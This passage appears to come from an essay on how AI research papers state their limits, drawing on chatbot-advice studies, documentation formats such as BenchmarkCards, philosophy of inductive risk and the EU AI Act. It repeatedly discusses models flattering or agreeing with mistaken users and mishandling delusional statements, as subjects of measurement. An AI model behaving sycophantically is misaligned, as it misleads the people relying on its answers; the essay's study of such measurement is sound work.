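Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* states the limit in its text but not in its headline. The article covers three studies, including the UK trial in which most participants said they had followed a chatbot's advice. It correctly reports that the conversations' effects on well-being faded within two to three weeks, and adds that the trial "didn't point to any harm in following the advice".

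That finding is a reason not to expect a chat to make anyone happier in the long term, but not a reason to stop asking a chatbot for help. Someone who asks for help with a CV wants a better job application, and the trial did not measure whether people made better decisions. According to a subheading, recent studies "confirm that you're better off finding a human therapist", but the trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist or with no help at all.

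The other two studies support the headline better. One is Cheng and colleagues' research on flattery and apologies. In the other, according to Popular Science, models responded inappropriately to statements suggesting a delusion 45 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for human therapists. This result is a good reason not to rely on those models in a mental health crisis, but it has little bearing on most questions about careers.

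Some of the negative emphasis came from the researchers. The article quotes their conclusion that the chatbots shaped decisions "without delivering lasting psychological value". A reader may take this as a criticism of the advice, although talking about hobbies produced no lasting benefit either. As with the university press releases, the reporting might have been more careful if the original wording had been.

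### Formats for stating limits

NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 to encourage authors to discuss limitations, but a year later Smith and colleagues described such discussion as still uncommon in machine learning. They also note that many limitations sections do little for readers. Some authors apologise for a flaw in the hope that reviewers will forgive it, and others mention it only to play it down. Fewer explain how the flaw affects their findings.

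Smith and colleagues developed REAL ML, a tool to help researchers write such an explanation. It lists common kinds of limitation and the project decisions that cause them. It also includes questions about each limitation, such as what else the researchers could have done and how they tried to reduce its effects. Thirty researchers helped to develop and test the tool, most by applying it to one of their own papers in an interview. Smith and colleagues report early evidence that it may make authors feel better prepared and more willing to discuss limitations. They recruited most participants through social media, so the sample may have favoured people who already cared about the subject. They also did not test whether readers understood the resulting statements better.

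Forms take time to fill in, and researchers have often ignored them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects much of the information automatically from existing records. Its website covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether the score can fairly be compared with others. Researchers and policymakers can choose different views of the same record.

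The first audit found little to collect. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the framework covers, and 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Such a card can alert readers that an explanation is missing, but it can't supply one.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes BenchmarkCards, which come closest to what a scope statement needs. The designers of a test record what it assumes, for example that one message contains all the relevant facts. Anyone who wants to use the model then marks which assumptions hold in their setting. The paper fills in a card for the Oxford medical trial and estimates how much accuracy the models or their users lost when each assumption failed.

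| What the model-only test assumed | What happened with users | Accuracy at naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors describe the case | Participants describe it themselves | Fell from 95% to 83% |
| One message is enough | People and models exchange several messages | Fell from 83% to 64% |
| The model's answer is final | The participant gives the final answer | Fell from 64% to 34% |

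A better benchmark could reveal the first two losses, which total 31 percentage points, because researchers can study them from conversations alone. The last 30 points require an experiment in which people make the decision. This distinction can help funders choose between another benchmark and a trial.

The numbers are less certain than they appear in the table. Dropping the first two assumptions in the opposite order could divide the 31 points differently, and the last figure is what remained. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, a plain-language account by Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), describes the 30 points as reflecting whether patients follow what the model tells them. But participants in the trial only named the conditions they suspected and did not follow any treatment. The paper acknowledges that the cards are "proposed but not validated".

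### Rewriting a vague disclaimer

Suppose a team has tested how often a model agrees with mistaken users, and its paper ends with a typical disclaimer:

> This study does not evaluate harm and does not cover high-stakes domains. Readers should be cautious when generalising our results.

Nobody could object to this, but nobody could act on it either. Readers learn that they should be careful, but not what to be careful about. A more useful version would name what the team measured, the step it left out, the likely direction of the error and the study that would fill the gap:

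> We gave the model 200 single-message prompts on everyday subjects in which the user was wrong. It agreed with the user in 50 of them (25 per cent). No real users took part, so we do not know how many people would have believed these answers, acted on them or come to harm. The rate is probably higher in conversations where users argue back, because in other studies models agreed more when users persisted. We wrote no medical prompts, so we do not know whether the rate would be higher or lower for them. Testing fifty matched pairs of ordinary and medical prompts, checked by a doctor, would help to show this. To learn about harm, researchers would need to give people facing real decisions either this model or one that agrees less, and record what they do and how it turns out.

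The new statement commits the team to claims that others can check. For example, a critic could dispute the prediction about long conversations by running some. The team is also right to admit ignorance about medicine, because tests at different levels of risk have found differences in both directions. A hospital could see that the 25 per cent figure does not apply to its patients, and a company comparing two versions of the model could see that the test might still be useful.

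The statement is much longer than a busy reader would like, so its most important part should also appear in the abstract and the press release. People who report the main result are more likely to repeat a short phrase attached to it, such as "in 200 single-message prompts, with no real users", than a paragraph at the end.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of effort can work. In the press-release trial, almost all the caveats that reached the news had been in the release. Adams and colleagues also cite research in which caveats made readers rate the scientists as less confident but did not reduce readers' interest, so some readers do notice them. Habits can also change. Fewer than 10 per cent of press releases about observational health studies contained a caveat about causation in 2014 and 2015, but more than 30 per cent of the drafts in the trial did before the researchers suggested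 any changes. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, likewise found fewer overstatements after the 2014 study, though other pressures may have contributed to the change.

The evidence for the newer formats is weaker. Smith and colleagues asked authors about their tool, and Reuel and colleagues counted missing documentation, but neither tested whether readers draw better conclusions. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign journalists, or officials who buy software, to read the same paper with either the vague disclaimer or the specific one. They could then ask these readers whether the study shows that the model agrees with mistaken users, that it misleads people, that it is harmful or that it is safe. If both groups gave the same answers, the longer statement would not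 be worth the space.

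## Does stating the limit relieve researchers of responsibility?

Researchers may still owe something to the people their result affects, even if readers understand a disclaimer perfectly. A common view is that scientists report what they found, and whoever acts on the findings is responsible for the consequences. Philosophers of science have disputed this view since the mid-twentieth century. Much of their argument concerns decisions that researchers make long before they write a limitations section.

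### How much evidence is enough?

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argues that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A researcher who runs a statistical test at the 5 per cent level makes the same kind of decision, accepting a one in 20 chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. The data don't show whether that risk is acceptable.

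Rudner thought that scientists who accept a hypothesis are committed to a judgement about how serious a mistake would be, whether or not they make it consciously. In his view, ignoring this does not make them more objective, because they still make the judgement, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers run similar risks well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The counts differed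 each time. The seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the growths and settled it by vote.

A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, so dioxins will look safer than they are and regulators may protect the public too little. If the pathologist treats every borderline growth as cancerous, industry may have to pay for unnecessary regulation. The state of Maine did relax its regulation after the 1990 count. Because pathologists can foresee both outcomes, Douglas argues, they have to consider which error is worse. In her view, values can guide how pathologists classify a doubtful slide, but wanting to find a tumour is not evidence that one is there.

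### Where to draw the line on flattery

A researcher who studies sycophancy also has borderline cases, such as an answer that begins by praising a business plan and mentions its fatal flaw in the last line. Suppose she gives 1,000 prompts to an old and a new version of a model.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly sycophantic answers | 200 | 120 |
| Borderline answers | 20 | 150 |
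| Rate if borderline answers don't count | 20% | 12% |
| Rate if they do count | 22% | 27% |

The new version flatters less under the strict definition but more under the loose one. If she wrongly chooses the strict definition, the company may release a model whose flattery is merely harder to spot. If she wrongly chooses the loose one, it may hold back a better model or train it to be needlessly blunt.

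Hiding from the raters which version wrote each answer would stop them from favouring one version, but any rule she chose for borderline answers would still affect the new version more, because most of those answers come from it. Douglas makes the same point about the rats. Most of the borderline growths were in rats given higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those rats anyway from other damage to the liver.

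More data would not help much either. Toxicologists can reduce both kinds of error by using more animals, though this is expensive. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. Prompts are far cheaper, but 1,000 more would produce more borderline answers.

Suppose the researcher chooses the strict definition, reports 20 and 12 per cent, and adds that her study does not evaluate harm. The disclaimer is true, but it concerns whether flattery leads to injury. She had already chosen which error to risk when she set the threshold for counting an answer as flattery. Readers who take the disclaimer seriously still won't know that the ranking depends on how she classified the borderline answers.

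However, Douglas's advice to consider the consequences is hard for this researcher to follow because she hasn't studied harm. Unlike a pathologist, who knows that cancer kills, she doesn't know whether subtle flattery misleads more people than bluntness drives away.

### Betz's answer: weaken the claim

In *In defence of the value free ideal*, Betz (2013) argues that scientists can avoid deciding which errors to risk. He grants that they must make this decision if they have to give a plain yes or no under uncertainty, but he denies that they have to give plain answers. They can report a range, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, or make the claim conditional on an assumption. Betz argues that if they weaken a claim far enough, they can always reach one that the evidence supports beyond reasonable doubt. His benchmark is the kind of statement that decision-makers rightly take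 for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia.

The researcher could write that 20 to 22 per cent of the old version's answers were sycophantic, compared with 12 to 27 per cent of the new version's, depending on how she counts borderline cases. She could add that she therefore cannot say which version is more sycophantic. The company would then decide which error it would rather risk.

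Betz wants this for political reasons. He argues that in a democracy legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set collective goals, and that people lose some autonomy if the findings they rely on contain somebody else's moral assumptions. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

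Few scope statements would meet Betz's standard, because a hedge of his kind changes the claim itself. "We did not evaluate harm" leaves the original claim unchanged and only disclaims a separate one about harm. To use his defence, a team has to report how its figure changes with the scoring threshold, which takes little extra work if an autograder has already given every answer a numerical score.

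### What hedging leaves undecided

Rudner anticipated a version of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, which could also be wrong. In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas extends the argument to every statement of uncertainty, because scientists still have to decide that the statement is accurate enough. Betz answers that some hedged claims leave no doubt worth worrying about. He seems to be right about the researcher's two ranges, because nobody risks much by believing her if she has counted correctly and stated both rules.

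His critics have a better case about the choices made before the count. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, points out that an inquiry involves many intermediate judgements, each of which could be wrong and have its own consequences. The researcher chose the prompts, decided whether the user was right in each one and wrote the autograder's instructions. Ten such choices, with two reasonable options for each, would give 1,024 versions of her study. She could change the threshold in minutes, but new prompts require new data, and nobody would read 1,024 sets of results. She therefore has to choose which uncertainties to report, and it makes sense to choose those where a mistake would do the most damage.

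Deciding what to measure raises the same problem. Hicks's review of *Exploring Inductive Risk* describes clinical trials that combine death, non-fatal heart attacks and readmission to hospital into a single outcome. A drug could improve that outcome by preventing heart attacks while slightly increasing deaths. Similarly, if a sycophancy score combined praise for a bad poem with agreement that a diabetic can skip insulin, the score could improve while agreement about insulin became more common, and a range around the score would not reveal this. The choice of terms matters too, because a developer will probably respond differently to a report of "sycophantic" answers than to a report of "encouraging" ones.

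Hedging also has a drawback because, as Brown notes, scientists gain certainty by giving up information. The researcher could safely state that both versions flattered in fewer than 30 per cent of answers, but that would not help a company choose between them. Deciding how much information to give up therefore means judging what readers need and how much a mistake would harm them.

Before Betz's paper appeared, Steele (2012) argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that advisers make value judgements for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons". Part of the argument concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. In the IPCC's vocabulary, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. An expert who puts the probability at around 90 per cent has to pick one of these terms, and the choice could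 make readers too worried or not worried enough.

But broad categories also help Betz because, as Parker argues in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, they are less sensitive to earlier choices. If scientists had built their climate models somewhat differently, their precise probabilities would have changed, but many findings rated "likely" would still be "likely". Similarly, the finding that the new version flatters in at least one answer in ten holds under either of the researcher's definitions. Coarse statements reduce the influence of value judgements but don't remove it.

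Parker also describes a problem in climate science that resembles a weak disclaimer. The report on one prominent study gave users precise probabilities and suggested they could use most of the distribution, but elsewhere it acknowledged that the study had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. According to Parker, experts sometimes offer estimates they are not willing to fully "own". A team does something similar when it ranks ten models to a tenth of a percentage point and then advises readers not to rely on the ranking.

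Frank (2017) argues in *Making Uncertainties Explicit* that scientists can hedge their findings and leave the value judgements to others if their methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Frank argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. A count of how often a model picks option A from a list might meet the condition about methods, but a sycophancy rate with many borderline cases probably would not. Journalists and chatbots often drop caveats, so few researchers who study AI can count on theirs reaching readers.

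Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that science cannot and should not be free of such values, but the dispute continues. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends the older proposal that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, partly on the grounds that letting values influence science conflicts with principles of scientific ethics. Whichever side is right, Betz's advice is good practice for the sycophancy researcher. Following it makes her threshold visible, but she still has to choose which prompts to use and which outcome to measure.

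### Foreseeable use in law

Lawmakers face a similar question when people use a product in ways its maker did not intend. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from this purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both.

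Suppose a company sells triage software for nurses in an emergency department. The company states in the manual that only nurses may use the software, but it can foresee that hurried staff will hand the tablet to patients. The statement helps define the intended purpose, but the company still has to assess the risks of patients entering their own symptoms and take suitable measures against those risks.

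The duty to assess these risks falls on providers, who develop a system, or have it developed, and then put it on the market or into service under their own name. Organisations that use a high-risk system, such as the hospital, have other duties, including following the provider's instructions. A researcher who only publishes a paper on sycophancy supplies no system. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A researcher therefore doesn't acquire a provider's duties by publishing a result that somebody misapplies, but might by turning the test into a commercial product.

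There are good reasons for this difference. A provider hears about problems from users and can redesign a product, warn its customers or withdraw it. An author can correct a paper but cannot control which systems other people choose because of it. If authors were liable for every foreseeable misreading, many would publish less, and they might first stop publishing results that companies dislike.

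The law therefore does not directly specify authors' duties. The distinction between providers and authors still matters for researchers at AI companies, because a limitations section in their paper does not reduce any duties the company has as a provider.

### The case for staying narrow

Critics of disclaimers can easily ask too much. If every team that measured flattery also had to draw a conclusion about harm, most would have no data to base it on. Readers are better off if researchers report a reliable rate and acknowledge the gap than if they add a guess about injuries, especially in the abstract beside the real result. Leaving out the guess also lets readers judge the risk for themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft birthday messages may reasonably accept a rate of flattery that would worry the researchers.

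Narrow studies also let specialists divide the work. The Oxford medical trial needed seven doctors to prepare ten cases. If a team of computer scientists added a medical section without such help, its figures would look as solid as the rest of the paper but be much less reliable. The team would do better to publish its prompts and scoring rules so that doctors could extend the study. Requiring studies to cover everything would also favour large companies, which can afford the doctors, over the academics who might check those companies' claims.

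The ethical argument for leaving harm out of experiments is stronger. Even Douglas, who wants values inside scientific reasoning, treats the limits on experiments with people as uncontroversial. Toxicologists cannot give people dioxins to see who develops cancer, so regulators rely on controlled animal studies. Nobody accuses toxicologists of evading the question, and a researcher who declines to give patients flattering medical advice deserves the same understanding. Her test prompts serve much the same purpose as the animal studies. Without such imperfect substitutes, regulators would have little evidence until people had been hurt.

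However, this argument excuses researchers only from experiments that expose people to serious risk. A team could still write medical prompts, because a doctor can mark answers that no patient will ever see. Cost and lack of expertise may explain why a team wrote none, but those are weaker excuses.

With better evidence out of reach, the 1978 rat study became central to how regulators set acceptable levels of dioxins. It had only 50 female rats at each dose, so it could not have detected the effect of a dose that gave cancer to one additional rat in 100. As Douglas explains, an apparent threshold below which dioxins did no harm might have been only the limit of what the study could detect. The lack of better evidence is the best excuse for a narrow design, but it also gives researchers a reason to think about how others will use their results.

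### A duty to name foreseeable uses

One middle position accepts that a disclaimer limits what authors assert, but holds that they still have a duty to say which foreseeable uses their result bears on. The sycophancy researcher would not have to show that flattery injures anyone. She might write:

> Companies may want to use these rates to decide which version to release. The ranking reverses if borderline answers count as sycophantic, so the rates are not enough to make that decision. People also ask these models about medicines, and we did not test whether the rates are similar for those questions.

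The case for this duty is that people can be responsible for a mistake they could easily have prevented, even if they never said anything false. A host who serves a cake containing nuts hasn't claimed it is safe for everyone, but should still warn a guest with a nut allergy. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whom Douglas discusses, thought that weighing the consequences of error was a job for those who apply a theory, not for the scientist. Douglas replies that people act on scientists' statements because scientists have authority, and that the public never sees many of the choices behind a result. In the example, only the researcher knows about the 150 borderline answers. The company can't weigh an uncertainty she hasn't reported, and neither can someone who uses the model because they can't afford a professional.

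The duty needs a boundary, because people use chatbots for almost everything. A workable rule would cover uses that researchers cite to explain why their study matters, and uses that published records show to be common. Zhou and Hu, for instance, cited virtual health advisers as a reason to study typing pauses, then tested conversations about hobbies. Under this rule, they would need to include a sentence on what the experiment does and does not show about health advisers. Researchers who claim broader relevance in their introductions would have more to explain, which seems fair.

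The most serious objection is that authors would have to make the kind of claim that a disclaimer is meant to prevent. If they write that a sycophancy rate bears on advice about medicines, they are making a medical judgement without having tested anything medical. If the connection turns out to be weak, they may have frightened patients away from a useful tool. Any list of uses will also be incomplete, and readers may assume that a use that is left out is safe. Cautious authors would then list everything, and the list would be no more informative than the vague disclaimer it replaced.

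John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, gives this objection some support. He reads the argument from inductive risk as a claim about scientists' obligations when they communicate, and argues that it does not apply to communication with the public. The sycophancy example suggests one reason to agree. An adviser with one client can ask which error the client fears most, but a published paper reaches developers, patients and regulators, who may fear opposite errors.

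This objection succeeds against a duty to predict harm or to decide for readers which error is worse, but it has less force against a duty to report a specific gap. The researcher needs no medical training to write that she doesn't know whether the rate is the same for questions about medicines, and the reversal of the ranking is a fact about her data. Betz could accept both statements. But the researcher still has to decide which gaps are important enough to mention, and she may leave out one that later matters a great deal. She has done nothing wrong if she could not reasonably have foreseen the use, but she can't claim she never thought of it if her introduction gave it as a reason for doing the study.
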